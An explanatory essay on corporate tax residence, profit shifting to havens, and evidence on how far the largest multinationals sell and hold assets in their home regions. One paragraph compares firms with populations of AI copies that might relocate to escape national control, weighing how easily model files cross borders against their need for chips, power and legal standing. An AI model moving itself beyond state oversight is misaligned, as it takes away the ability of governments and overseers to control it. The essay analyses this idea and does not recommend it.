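# Why multinational companies stay tied to large markets while their profits move on paper, and whether AI systems would be tied in the same way

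## What it means for a company to be in a country

A multinational enterprise, or multinational, is a parent company together with the businesses it controls in other countries, called affiliates. The parent has its headquarters in the home country. An affiliate might be a factory company in Mexico or a sales company in Germany. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that writes many of the world's tax and statistical standards, defines control as more than half of the votes in a business, held directly or through a chain of other companies. This definition is in *Links between FDI and other statistics*, a chapter of the OECD's rules for counting foreign direct investment (FDI). US statistics use a lower threshold. According to *Key Terms*, a glossary to the US figures, an owner needs only 10% of the voting shares to be a parent,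 so counts of "affiliates" from different sources do not always cover the same businesses.

No country's law creates such a group as a whole. A company can incorporate only under national law, as Kobrin (2009), in *Sovereignty@Bay*, points out, and a multinational is therefore an assemblage of national companies with a common owner. One consequence is that the group can be in several countries at once, and in different senses of "in". Multinationals shift some 36% of their profits to tax havens by the estimate of Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, while most of their workers, equipment and customers stay in large economies. (A tax haven here is a low-tax country where foreign firms book profits far out of proportion to their activity there.)

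### Five locations of one company

An imaginary company that makes hospital scanners has a place of incorporation, which is the country where its founders first registered it. For some purposes, only the place of incorporation matters. The United States, for example, looks at nothing else when it decides whether a company is resident there for tax (Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues, 2021, *The Current International Tax Regime*).

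The scanner maker also has a place of management, which many countries, including Britain and Germany, use as a second test of residence. In practice this test often depends on where the board of directors meets, so a company can satisfy it by flying its directors to the chosen country a few times a year, making the decisions there and keeping careful minutes. Because countries apply different tests, a company can be resident in two of them or in none. If it incorporates in a country that tests only management, and its managers work in a country that tests only incorporation, neither country counts it as a resident. An important Apple subsidiary was once resident nowhere for tax purposes.

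The engineers, the factory and the laboratories also matter for tax, because under most treaties a country may tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which usually means a physical presence such as a plant or a sales office. The hospitals that buy the scanners may be in yet another country. Selling to them does not by itself give their government a right to tax the seller's profit, and a firm can now sell a great deal in a country where it has no staff. In the *Introduction* to the same book, Devereux and his co-authors treat most of what a business does as fairly mobile and its customers as fairly immobile, and they base their tax reform proposals on that difference.

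The last location is the country where the firm books its profit. That depends on contracts inside the group, which set which affiliate owns the patents, which one lends the money, and which one bears the risk if a product fails.

Shareholders could be a sixth, since they may live anywhere. *Fundamental Reform Options*, another chapter of the book, lists four places where governments could in principle tax a multinational: where its owners are, where its headquarters is, where its activities and assets are, and where its customers are. The chapter's reason is that profit needs all four and none is sufficient to produce it. If that is right, accountants cannot trace a profit to one country where it "really" arose. Statisticians can still compare where a company books its profit with where its real activity is, meaning its employees, tangible assets, research and sales to outside customers.

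The historian Geoffrey Jones, quoted in the World Bank's *The nationality of multinationals*, says that in the nineteenth century a firm's registration, shareholders and managers often pointed to different countries. Firms' national identities became clearer in the twentieth century, then more ambiguous again towards its end.

### How profit moves while the work stays

Suppose the scanner maker earns a profit of 100 a year in a large economy that taxes profit at 25%. It sets up an affiliate in a country with a 5% rate and buys new shares in it for cash. The affiliate uses the cash to buy the group's patents and licenses them back to the parent for a royalty of 60 a year. The royalty is a business cost to the parent, so its taxable profit falls to 40.

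| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profit booked in the large economy | 100 | 40 |
| Profit booked in the low-tax country | 0 | 60 |
| Tax paid in the large economy (25%) | 25 | 10 |
| Tax paid in the low-tax country (5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Total tax | 25 | 13 |
| Workers and machines in the large economy | all | all |

The group has saved 12 without moving any workers or machines. If the parent's country exempts foreign dividends, as many do, the affiliate can send its income home with no further tax. Booking profit in a low-tax country without moving the work or equipment that earned it is called profit shifting.

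The scheme works because tax authorities treat the companies in a group as if they were independent and, within limits, accept the contracts between them. A firm that paid 60 to an unrelated inventor would have only 40 left. Here the payer and the payee have the same owner, so the 60 stays within the group.

Shifting profits is harder in practice than in the invented example. If the affiliate paid full value for the patents and the large economy taxed the parent's gain on the sale, that government would already have taxed the expected value of the later royalties, so the company saves the most tax when it sells the patents at a low price. The large economy might also tax the royalties as they leave the country, although the OECD's model treaty, which most tax treaties follow, does not allow this. Since reforms that the OECD proposed in 2015, a low-tax affiliate can claim royalty income only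 if it has staff who exercise "control" over the patents, so some people now have to move along with the legal ownership.

Groups commonly shift profits in two other ways. A group can set the transfer prices at which its companies sell goods and services to one another, so that the affiliate in the low-tax country buys at low prices or sells at high ones. It can also have that affiliate lend money to the parent, sometimes money the parent has just put into it. The interest then reduces profit where tax is high and adds to it where tax is low.

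Devereux and his co-authors infer in *Fundamental Reform Options* that a business that can move its profit on paper has less reason to move its factory. If governments stopped companies from shifting profit this way, differences in tax rates would give them a reason to move real activity instead, and more of it might leave. Workers and machines may therefore stay put partly because profit moves so easily, and their staying does not prove that they could not go.

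### The dispute over footloose firms

The worry that large firms might escape state control is older than modern tax planning. The term "multinational corporation" dates from 1960, when the American administrator David Lilienthal used it for companies based in one country that also operate under the laws of others. Companies then expanded rapidly abroad, and by the end of the decade some prominent writers thought states were losing power to them. The economist Charles Kindleberger wrote in 1969 that the nation-state was "just about through as an economic unit". George Ball, a former American diplomat, thought national borders too narrow for modern business and suggested "denationalizing" the largest companies under a treaty that an international institution would administer. The head of Dow Chemical dreamed of a headquarters on a neutral island, beholden to no nation.

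Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) came to represent this mood, largely because of its title and an opening line that described sovereign states as suddenly "feeling naked", but its argument was narrower. As Kobrin reconstructs it, Vernon held that most governments would be reluctant to give up the advantages of multinationals, that an affiliate in a worldwide group could never serve one country's interests single-mindedly, and that one state could use a multinational to exert influence on another. These claims concern how much control a government has in practice and don't imply that firms had escaped governments' authority. Vernon spent years correcting the record. In *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after* (1981) he complained of careless attributions, and in *Sovereignty at Bay: Twenty Years After* (1993) he warned young authors against any title "that carries only half the message".

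A case from 1964 shows the kind of trouble Vernon had in mind. The French affiliate of Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, had agreed to supply trailers to a French manufacturer for eventual delivery to China. French law permitted the sale and the French government encouraged it, but American law prohibited trade with China. The US Treasury ordered Fruehauf's headquarters, which was within its reach, to make the affiliate withdraw, and did not approach the affiliate itself. Kobrin calls the outcome mixed, but in most such cases from the 1950s to the 1970s the American parents did stop their affiliates from trading with the forbidden countries. Fruehauf was subject to two governments' claims of authority over the same contract, and the home government had more leverage.

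The argument revived around 1990, when Robert Reich, later the US labor secretary, maintained that American companies were becoming so global that their links with the American economy were rapidly disappearing. The economist Laura Tyson replied in The American Prospect with official figures. In 1988 the parent companies' US operations held 78% of American multinationals' assets, made 70% of their sales and employed 74% of their workers, all higher shares than in 1977. Research was even more concentrated at home, with only 8.6% done abroad in 1988, down from 9.4% in 1980. These figures are good evidence against an exodus in those years, but much weaker evidence about why the firms stayed, because their home country was also the biggest market.

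Political scientists then compared firms of different nationalities. In *National structures and multinational corporate behavior*, Pauly and Simon Reich (1997) reasoned that if the world economy were really becoming global, leading companies should be losing their national character and growing alike. They found little sign of this at the core of German, Japanese and American firms. With Doremus and Keller, they concluded in *The Myth of the Global Corporation* (1998) that the policies and values of their home countries still decisively shaped the leading multinationals. Differences between German and Japanese firms do point to the influence of the home country, since a large market alone would not produce them. But a firm can keep a national style and still be able to leave. Germany, Japan and the United States are also all large economies, so these comparisons cannot show whether firms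 are tied to a country because it is their home or because its market is large.

Rugman later argued in *The Regional Multinationals* that a firm's home region (whichever of North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific holds its headquarters) matters more than its home country or the world as a whole. Kobrin thinks the multinationals of Vernon's day reinforced the system of states, but he is less sure about what came after them. He describes alliances of firms that have no common owner or clear centre and whose markets are increasingly electronic. Incorporation and access to territory matter much less for these alliances.

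### Three claims about what holds a firm in place

Much of this dispute mixed up claims that need different evidence. The claims all concern anchoring, which is how much worse off an actor would be if it left a state than if it complied with it, but they differ on which state anchors the actor.

The home-country claim is that a company's country is the state where its parent has its headquarters, because its senior managers, core research and political connections are there. Companies that easily moved all of these abroad would be evidence against this claim, as would companies whose staff and assets were spread across countries in the same proportions as their sales. Firms from small countries are the best test, because market size makes it hard to explain why a Swiss company would keep most of its research in Switzerland while selling almost nothing there.

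The large-market claim is that a company is tied to the countries where its customers are, at home or abroad. Governments can withhold market access, meaning the permission and practical ability to sell to a country's customers, and a firm will put up with a lot to keep it. Honda fits this claim better than the home-country one. It began making cars in the United States when Japanese car exports there were limited between 1981 and 1985, and by about 1990 it sold more cars there than in Japan. Evidence against the claim would be firms that rejected a large market's terms, lost the market and did well anyway, or firms that kept selling there while ignoring its rules. A company that closes its offices in a country but keeps its customers there and obeys the law is not a counterexample, because its customers still tie it to the country.

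The more modest legal-order claim is that a firm needs the courts and property law of some state, but not of any particular one. Moving a registration abroad is consistent with this, because the firm only exchanges one legal order for another. A large business that held property and enforced its contracts with no state behind it would be evidence against the claim. The royalty scheme, if anything, supports it, since the 60 is worth having only because one state recognises the affiliate's title to the patents and another protects them against copying. But this tie gives any single government little leverage as long as other governments offer a register and a court.

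Some writers treat large firms as a precedent for populations of AI copies that might choose where to operate and so escape national control. The comparison is imperfect. A trained AI model is a set of files, which anyone who holds them can copy across a border far more easily than a company can move a factory, but running it takes chips and electricity located in some state's territory. A multinational consists of companies that can legally own property, make contracts and sue or be sued in their own name, whereas AI systems have no legal standing. If firms stay in a country because they need its customers, an AI system that needed no customers would be freer than any firm has been. If they stay because they need its property and contract law, an AI system would have to do without that protection or depend on a person or company that has it.

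## Economic theory of what moves and what stays

The royalty scheme saved the scanner maker 12 a year. Moving its whole business to the low-tax country would have saved it 20, because all 100 of its profit would have been taxed at 5%. Economic theory offers four reasons why most firms pass up the larger saving. Trade and investment decline with distance, fixed costs make it more profitable to produce where demand is large, suppliers and skilled workers cluster together, and a seller cannot relocate its customers.

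### Distance and market size

Two countries trade more with each other the larger their economies are, and less the further apart they are. Economists call this the gravity relation, because its simplest form resembles Newton's law:

Xᵢⱼ = k × Yᵢ × Yⱼ / (Dᵢⱼ)ᵇ

X is the value of trade between countries i and j, Y is each country's GDP, D is the distance between them, k is a constant, and b measures how quickly trade falls off with distance. Estimates of b tend to be close to 1, so doubling the distance roughly halves trade. Freight is only part of the reason, because distance also brings slower deliveries, unfamiliar laws and languages, and difficulty sending an engineer abroad to repair a scanner.

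*Gravity Equations* (Head and Mayer, 2013) distinguishes three definitions of the gravity relation. The versions now in common use also account for what it costs each country to trade with all the others. If one country raises its tariffs on all imports, for example, two other countries will probably trade more with each other, even though nothing between them has changed. Investment follows a similar pattern, since a distant factory is harder to supervise and to supply with parts and know-how.

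The gravity relation describes flows between countries and does not explain why a particular firm stays. Fixed costs come closer to explaining it. Suppose a scanner plant costs 40 a year to run, however many scanners it makes. A large economy buys 90 scanners a year, a small one buys 10, and shipping a scanner between them costs 1. With a single plant, the company pays 10 a year for shipping if it builds in the large economy and 90 if it builds in the small one. A plant in each would save the 10 but add another 40 in fixed costs, so the company builds only in the large economy. If shipping cost 5 a scanner, a second plant would pay for itself. If shipping cost nothing, the size of the local market would not affect where the company builds, so the argument is weaker for products delivered over a cable.

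Multinationals are drawn to places with cheap access to demand, which are not always big countries. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called market potential. It adds up the spending of every country that a plant could sell to, giving less weight to countries that are costly to reach. Belgium has a small population but considerable market potential because it borders Germany and France. A tariff can take away much of that potential, so the pull of a large market depends partly on decisions its government can reverse.

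### Clusters

A scanner factory needs firms that make magnets and detectors, and engineers who have built such machines before. Where several manufacturers are close together, specialised suppliers have enough business to survive and engineers can change employers without moving house. A company that leaves on its own loses these advantages, even if wages and taxes are lower in its new location. Each firm stays partly because the others do, which makes a cluster resistant to small differences in tax, but if enough firms left, the rest might follow quickly.

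Clusters do not have to be in large countries. Hodge's *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* mentions both Silicon Valley, which has few factories but many programmers and engineers, and banking and insurance in Switzerland. A firm can depend on a cluster in a country that is neither its home nor its main market, so clustering gives no general support to either the home-country claim or the large-market claim.

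### Customers who stay put

A scanner maker can move its factory, but not the hospitals that buy from it. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, built a theory of regulation on this difference, arguing that the European Union can spread its rules through much of world commerce without treaties or other governments' cooperation because foreign firms want to sell there. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

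Bradford sets five conditions. The market has to be large enough that losing it would cost a firm more than obeying its rules. The government needs regulatory capacity, which *Even Giants* (2022) defines as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules for its own market. If officials never detect violations, even a large market gives the government little influence over firms. The rules also have to be stricter than those elsewhere, because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the looser ones. They must apply to something that cannot move elsewhere. A bank that dislikes a rule on trading may be able to trade from another financial centre, whereas a company that sells toys to European families has to sell them in Europe. Finally, the firm must find it cheaper or simpler to follow one standard everywhere than to keep separate versions for different markets. Bradford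 calls this last condition non-divisibility.

A large market, capable regulators and customers who stay put are enough if a government only wants foreign firms to obey inside its own territory. The other two conditions, strictness and non-divisibility, matter if it also wants those firms to change what they do in other countries.

The theory supports the large-market claim, and several technology companies have accepted a large market's rules to keep their customers. But the theory concerns sales, and a manufacturer can follow every EU rule from a factory in Japan. Immobile customers therefore give a government influence over a firm's products without giving the firm much reason to put workers in that market. The influence can also weaken. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* attributes Europe's influence in technology to its position as the largest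 importer of digital services, its fairly open markets and the lack of rival global standards.

### How paper shifting can keep a factory at home

A firm that moves may face longer shipping routes, lose suppliers, and lose engineers who refuse to go. All such losses can be expressed as a yearly cost of moving. For example, two firms might each earn 100 and face the same tax rates as the scanner maker, but moving would cost one of them 15 a year and the other 30. Instead of moving, each could book 60 of its profit in the haven and pay lawyers and accountants 3 to arrange it.

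| | Tax | Other costs | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and book all profit at home | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Stay and book 60 in the haven | 13 | 3 | 84 |
| Move everything, at a moving cost of 15 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Move everything, at a moving cost of 30 | 5 | 30 | 65 |

The firm with moving costs of 30 stays whether or not it can shift profit on paper, because moving saves only 20 in tax. The other firm would gain 5 by moving but gains 9 by staying and shifting profit, so it stays. If it couldn't shift profit, it would move. More generally, firms with moving costs below 11 move even when they can shift profit, while firms with moving costs between 11 and 20 stay only because they can.

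The invented fee of 3 is close to what firms seem to pay. *Tax Policy, Investment and Profit Shifting* (Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, 2024) puts the average cost of setting up a shifting scheme at 1.5% of a firm's true taxable profit, and the cost of using it at another 3.1%. On a profit of 100, these costs total 4.6, so the net gain from shifting would be 7.4, still more than the 5 from moving.

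Few firms choose between staying and moving everything. Far more often they decide how much to invest in each country, and profit shifting affects that decision too. Suppose the home country raises its tax rate from 25% to 26%. On a profit of 100, a firm that books all of it at home pays 1 more in tax. A firm that books only 40 there pays 0.4 more, so it has less reason to cut its investment. *Balancing profit shifting and investment* uses British tax returns to estimate that a one-point rise reduces capital by 0.8% at firms that shift aggressively and by 1.8% at firms that do not shift. An earlier version of the study put the figures at 0.4% and 1.9%. Both versions find a smaller reduction at firms that shift aggressively, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the study models firms.

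*Europe's corporate tax trilemma*, by Barata da Rocha, Dom and colleagues, looks for the same effect in investment between EU countries. Before 2015, a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with about 8% less foreign direct investment, and after governments began to restrict profit shifting, with 14% less. We would expect this if profit shifting had been protecting investment in high-tax countries. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because much else changed in Europe after 2015, and direct investment figures include money that only passes through holding companies. The paper also says that consumers, skilled labour and legal certainty still anchor investment, and that tax matters at the margin.

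### What should happen when a haven closes

On the view set out so far, tax havens complement factories in large economies by making those factories cheaper to keep. The opposing view is that the two compete for the same investment. Hodge, who wrote for the Tax Foundation, a US research group that generally favours lower taxes, rejects the economist Gabriel Zucman's summary that "machines don't move to low-tax places; paper profits do". Hodge argues that patents and algorithms are real capital because companies spend billions on the research behind them. Small countries cannot easily attract heavy industry, so they use low taxes to attract this capital and the skilled work that comes with it.

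Hodge is right that a patent can be worth more than a factory, but one of his own sources suggests that the work usually doesn't move with the patent. This EU study looked at "patent boxes", which are special low tax rates on income from patents. In most cases, companies moved their patents to the countries that offered these rates without any matching growth in research or in the number of inventors there. The study also found that this could change when a country gave the low rate only to companies that did research locally. Havens can therefore compete for real activity, depending on the terms they offer.

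Both views predict that companies will report more profit in large economies if a haven closes, so figures on booked profit cannot settle the dispute. The views differ on whether companies will then employ more workers and equipment in those economies. They should employ less of both if havens and factories are complements, and more if the two compete, because the haven no longer draws investment away.

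The example suggests that either can happen. Suppose the haven keeps its 5% rate but stops companies from booking profit there unless they also work there. The firm with moving costs of 15 now leaves, because it gains 5 by doing so. Suppose instead that the haven raises its rate to 25% for everyone. Moving no longer saves any tax, so that firm stays. So does a firm with moving costs of 8, which would previously have gained 12 by moving and 9 by shifting profit. If another haven is still open, many firms will book their profit there instead.

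The evidence from actual closures is mixed. US companies cut investment and jobs at home after Congress ended a tax break for profits booked in Puerto Rico, which fits the first view. After a 2002 reform made Italian groups pay Italian tax on income booked in blacklisted havens, their British affiliates reported more taxable profit in Britain. But in the November 2024 version of their study, Bilicka and colleagues found no average effect on the affiliates' investment there, and only suggestive evidence of a fall among those that had previously reported no taxable profit.

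### Estimating the two responses separately

Ferrari and colleagues built a model in which production and booked profit can respond differently to tax. It covers 40 countries that account for about 90% of world GDP. For each affiliate, a company chooses one country to produce in and one to book the profit in. The company compares the after-tax profit from every possible pair, given wages, market potential, tax rates, the difficulty of producing far from headquarters and the cost of shifting profit. A random element makes some firms unusually good at producing in a particular place or at avoiding tax.

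The main results are two elasticities, which give the percentage change in profit when the share that a firm keeps after tax changes by 1%. Ferrari and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 2.0 for profit reported in the countries where firms produce and 6.8 for profit booked in havens. If a large economy raises its tax rate from 25% to 26%, the profit reported there falls by about 2.7%, other things being equal. If a haven raises its rate from 5% to 6%, it loses about 7% of the profit shifted to it.

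These estimates come from comparing affiliates of the same firm in the same year. The sample has over 216,000 observations for the large economies but only 2,649 for havens, and the margins of error are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 3.7 for the large economies and 4.3 to 9.4 for havens. An earlier version of the paper, *Profit-shifting Frictions and the Geography of Multinational Activity* (2023), used different data and put the estimates at 2.6 and 7.9. In both versions booked profit is about three times as responsive, and that ratio is probably more reliable than either estimate alone. The lower elasticity is not close to zero, but it measures reported profit, which is only a rough guide to what happens to factories and jobs.

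Distance seems to have some effect on where companies shift profit, even when the profit moves only in the accounts. Chinese and Japanese companies shift profit mostly to Hong Kong and Singapore, while European havens mainly receive it from the United States and the rest of Europe. Ferrari and colleagues find that shifting costs more when the haven is further away, and less when it is a former colony of the country where the profit arose.

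The model also contains something like the home-country claim. To match the actual pattern of production, it needs a typical penalty of about 50% on the cost of producing outside the headquarters country. Ferrari and colleagues infer this penalty from how much firms produce at home, so it measures the strength of the tie but doesn't show whether managers, politics or habit cause it.

In the model's simulations, when Singapore stops being a haven, profit shifting out of the United States falls by only 4%, because much of the profit goes to other havens, notably Hong Kong. In the 2023 version, where Singapore taxes away all the profit that foreign firms shift there, some firms leave the United States and its GDP falls by 0.01%. When all profit shifting ends worldwide, US corporate tax revenue rises by 7.2% and real income falls by 0.5%. A worldwide minimum tax of 15% reduces US profit shifting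 by more than a third. US production rises by 0.03% at first, but ends up 0.15% lower once companies have had time to close or relocate their headquarters.

The long-run losses fit the view that profit shifting helps to keep activity in large economies, but the loss of production is very small compared with the change in booked profit. The model may also leave out part of the real response, because it includes neither the fixed cost of running a plant nor local networks of suppliers. In practice these would keep many firms where they are after a tax change, but if a cluster began to break up, the losses could be much larger than in the simulations.

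## Company accounts on where the largest firms sell and hold assets

Ferrari and colleagues inferred the pull of the headquarters country from a model. Annual reports show more directly where companies do business. Accounting standards require listed companies to divide their figures into the segments their managers use, and many large companies report sales, and sometimes assets, for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Rugman and Verbeke (2004) used these figures in *A perspective on regional and global strategies of multinational enterprises* to test the common belief that the largest multinationals had become global.

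### Four groups of companies

Rugman and Verbeke used 2001 figures for Fortune magazine's list of the 500 companies with the largest revenue. They found regional sales for 380 companies, which earned 79.2% of the revenue of all 500. On average, these companies made 71.9% of their sales in their home region. Of the 380, 365 reported enough detail for Rugman and Verbeke to place them in one of four groups.

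| Group | Where the company makes its sales | Companies | Average share of sales in the home region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-region | At least 50% in the home region | 320 | 80.3% |
| Bi-regional | At least 20% in each of two regions, under 50% in any one | 25 | 42.0% |
| Host-region | Over 50% in a region other than the home region | 11 | 30.9% |
| Global | At least 20% in each of the three regions, under 50% in any one | 9 | 38.3% |

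The home-region group made up 88% of the 365 companies. Many of the other 135 companies on Fortune's list sold nothing outside their home region, so fuller data would probably have raised that share. The nine global companies were Canon, Coca-Cola, Flextronics, IBM, Intel, LVMH, Nokia, Philips and Sony. Most were in computers, telecommunications or other high technology.

Suppose the scanner maker is based in Germany and makes 48% of its sales in Europe, 28% in North America, 18% in Asia-Pacific and 6% elsewhere. It is bi-regional, because two regions reach 20% and none reaches 50%. If Asian hospitals bought a little more and the shares became 46%, 27%, 21% and 6%, the company would be global. If European orders grew instead and the shares became 51%, 26%, 17% and 6%, it would join the home-region group, which also includes supermarket chains that have never opened a shop abroad.

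Rugman and Verbeke chose 50% because they assumed that a region with more than half of a company's sales would shape and constrain most of its important decisions. They took 20% as a sign of impressive success in a market. Verbeke, Oh and Jain (2025), in *What is the future of regional multinational enterprises?*, defend both figures on much the same grounds and add that a newcomer must win its 20% from established local rivals. These are reasonable guesses about how boards think, but sales figures cannot confirm them.

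Although there were only 11 host-region companies, they matter for anchoring because their headquarters and main market were in different regions. Eight had their headquarters in Europe and made most of their sales in North America, among them the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Honda and News Corporation, then based in Australia, also sold mostly in North America. The only American company in the group was Manpower, a staffing firm that sold more in Europe than at home. Rugman and Verbeke explain most of these cases by the size of the US economy, which fits the large-market claim.

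### Assets, and later years

A company could sell mostly near its headquarters and still make its products anywhere. *The dynamics of regional and global multinationals, 1999-2008* (Oh and Rugman, 2014) therefore covers assets as well as sales for the Fortune 500 over ten years. The companies averaged 70% of their sales and 72% of their assets in their home region. Nearly 80% were classed as home-region companies and 4% as global. Few changed class during the decade, and Oh and Rugman found no trend towards globalisation.

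*Global, Local, or Regional?* (Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen, 2016) gives higher figures for 2007 alone, 75.5% of sales and 78% of assets. In both sets, assets are slightly more concentrated at home than sales, so the largest companies were not, on the whole, selling at home while holding their assets elsewhere. But assets in company accounts are only a rough guide to where factories and equipment are, because they can include patents and cash.

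Rosa, Gugler and Verbeke repeated the original exercise with the 2017 Fortune list in *Regional and Global Strategies of MNEs* (2020). Many large companies were still in the home-region group, though the tendency was weaker, and 36 were now global. The nine global companies of 2004 were 2.5% of the sample, while 36 would be 7% of the full list of 500 and a larger share of the companies that published usable figures. Companies had joined and left the list in the meantime, so the increase does not mean that 27 of the earlier companies had become global. Even so, the stability that Oh and Rugman found up to 2008 does not seem to have lasted.

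### Moving the thresholds

The scanner maker shows how easily a company can change groups. When Osegowitsch and Sammartino (2008) sorted Rugman's data again with other thresholds in *Reassessing (home-)regionalisation*, a significant share of the companies became bi-regional or global. They called the original results "far from robust". They also followed companies over time and found that large firms were increasingly selling outside their home region, which conflicts with Oh and Rugman's result for an overlapping period.

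Several well-known companies were close to the 20% threshold for sales in Asia. McDonald's made 14.8% of its sales there, Eastman Kodak 17.2%, the mining company Anglo American 17.8% and 3M 18.9%. A threshold of 14% would have made all four global. Missing data also affected how companies were classified. The drug company Glaxo reported 28.6% of its sales in Europe and 49.2% in the United States, but did not disclose where it made the other 22.2%. Rugman's scheme classified it as bi-regional. Under one of the alternative schemes, Asian sales above 10% would have made it global, and Osegowitsch and Sammartino think its Asian sales were probably that high.

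They also counted sales in dollars and found that, of 219 companies with sufficient data, 97 sold more than $1 billion a year in each of the two regions outside their own, and another 35 did so in one of them. Dollar sales may be more useful than percentage shares for judging how closely a company is tied to a market. A company with revenue of $50 billion that makes 4% of its sales in Asia-Pacific earns $2 billion there. Under Rugman's scheme, Asia-Pacific hardly matters to that company, but the company might well change a product or accept an inspection to keep those sales.

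Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen reply that later studies with new methods and data confirmed the main conclusion, a strong bias towards the home region. This is a fair defence of the broad pattern, since an average of 70% or more of sales in one region does not depend on any threshold. It does not support the figure of nine, which depends heavily on where the thresholds are set.

Other critics objected to the three regions themselves and proposed grouping countries by culture, income or political institutions. Nguyen (2018), in *The regional MNE and coordination of MNE organizational structures*, answers that researchers have to work with the regions that companies report. Accounting standards require separate figures only for segments that reach 10% of a company's revenue, profit or assets, so few companies would publish figures for a dozen cultural clusters. This explains why researchers use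 the three regions, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones for explaining how companies behave.

### Home country or home region

Rugman and Verbeke include domestic sales in the home region. Two invented companies show what difference this makes.

| Share of sales | American company | Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 70% | 5% |
| Rest of the home region | 5% | 70% |
| Other two regions | 25% | 25% |
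| **Home region in total** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Home region's share of foreign sales** | **17%** | **74%** |

Both companies are in the home-region group and have the same score. But the American company sells mostly at home and exports mainly to other continents, while the Dutch company sells almost nothing at home and depends on the rest of Europe. Some researchers therefore exclude domestic sales, arguing that including them overstates how regional companies are. Nguyen objects that domestic sales are too important to companies from large economies to ignore. Foreign sales alone are better for showing where a company has expanded. Total sales are better for studying anchoring, which depends on what the company would lose if a market closed to it.

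Even the regional pattern in foreign sales may not need a special explanation. The gravity relation already predicts that a German company will sell more in France than in Japan. Countries' GDP and the trade between them account for much of the regional concentration of foreign direct investment, which leaves less for any distinctive company strategy to explain. Osegowitsch and Sammartino cite a preliminary study by Hejazi, which found that distance and differences in size between individual countries explained where American multinationals made their sales, and that adding the region explained nothing more.

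Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen answer that distance jumps at the edge of a region. Oceans and time zones separate the continents, while trade agreements or a common currency bring countries within a region closer together, so a measure that treats distance as increasing smoothly leaves out part of the barrier. Nguyen also describes a 2013 study by Rugman and Oh in which a company's home region explained more about its international expansion than its home country did. The dispute has not been clearly settled. It bears on how durable the tie is, because governments can dismantle a trade bloc but cannot change the physical distance between countries such as Japan and Germany.

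### Suppliers, staff and research

In *A Global Value Chain Analysis of the ‘Regional Strategy’ Perspective* (2016), Mudambi and Puck argue that sales can't show how global a company's operations are. A company can sell mainly in Europe while buying parts in Asia and doing research in California.

Nguyen uses the furniture company IKEA as an example for the opposing view, but in 2010 IKEA made 79% of its sales in Europe and had 103,500 of its 127,000 employees there. It also bought most of its goods in Europe, though its purchases were much more spread out than its sales. Europe supplied 62% of its goods and Asia 34%, while Asia and Australia together accounted for only 6% of its sales.

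Companies from small countries are the best test of the home-country claim. Verbeke, Eschmann and Gugler (2025), in *Asymmetries in Firm-Level Globalization*, applied the four groups to the largest Swiss multinationals. By sales, 42.1% were home-region, 28.9% were bi-regional and 21.1% were global. The global share is far higher than among the companies of 2004, as one would expect of firms that must find most of their customers abroad. But when the researchers used patented inventions to measure where the companies created knowledge, none was global, and research seemed more concentrated in the home region than sales.

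This supports the view that companies keep their research closer to headquarters than their customers, even when the home market gives them little reason to. It doesn't prove the home-country claim, because the home region here is Europe, so a company with laboratories in Basel, Munich and Cambridge would look the same as one with all its laboratories in Basel.

Unlike Rugman and Verbeke, Jeong and Siegel (2020), in *How important is regional vs. global scope?*, found that American multinationals are significantly more global than earlier research had acknowledged. They used official US survey data instead of annual reports and looked at production as well as sales. Some of the disagreement comes from their revised definitions of regional and global. Both findings can also be partly true. A company that makes 60% of its sales in North America and splits the rest evenly between Europe and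 Asia has most of its business in its home region but still has a lot to lose in all three.

### Mostly foreign and mostly regional

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, has published another measure, the transnationality index, since 1995. It averages the foreign shares of a company's assets, sales and employees. Scores range from 0 for a company with no foreign business to 100 for one with nothing in its home country.

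UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* gives preliminary figures for the 100 largest non-financial multinationals in 2025. Foreign countries accounted for 52% of their assets, 57% of their sales and 50% of their employees, an average of 53%. When this average is calculated for each company and all companies are weighted equally, the result is 63%, so the biggest companies on the list must have lower foreign shares than the others. For the 100 largest multinationals from developing economies, the foreign shares in 2024 were 28% of assets, 37% of sales and 34% of employees.

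A score of 63 seems hard to reconcile with companies that make 70% or 80% of their sales in one region. The gap is partly because UNCTAD lists large multinationals, while Fortune's list includes big businesses that hardly operate abroad. The rest is mostly because UNCTAD counts a sale as foreign once it crosses a national border, whereas Rugman and Verbeke count it as outside the home region only if it reaches another continent. The Dutch and American companies in the table both make 75% of their sales in their home region, but the Dutch company makes 95% of its sales abroad and the American company only 30%. If assets and staff followed the same pattern as sales, the index would be 95 for the Dutch company and 30 for the American one.

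Real companies show the same overlap. Rugman and Verbeke report that, of the 20 companies with the highest transnationality scores in UNCTAD's 2002 edition, twelve were home-region companies, five were bi-regional, two were host-region and only Philips was global.

The index is therefore better evidence on the home-country claim, and Rugman's measure is better evidence on regions. Half of the assets and staff of the largest multinationals are outside the home country, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the home-country claim. But the index does not show which foreign countries they are in, so a high score could mean dependence on one large market or small operations in 50 countries. The score also depends on the size of the home country, so opening a plant 200 kilometres from headquarters may raise a Dutch company's score but not a Texan company's.

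Changes over time are easier to interpret, because a company's home country usually stays the same. UNCTAD compared the same companies in 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. For 36 American multinationals, the average foreign share of assets fell from 43% to 39%, because their domestic assets grew faster than their foreign ones. The share hardly changed for European companies, and rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points for companies from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's foreign share rose from less than 5% to more than 20%, and Sony's from about 25% to more than 65%.

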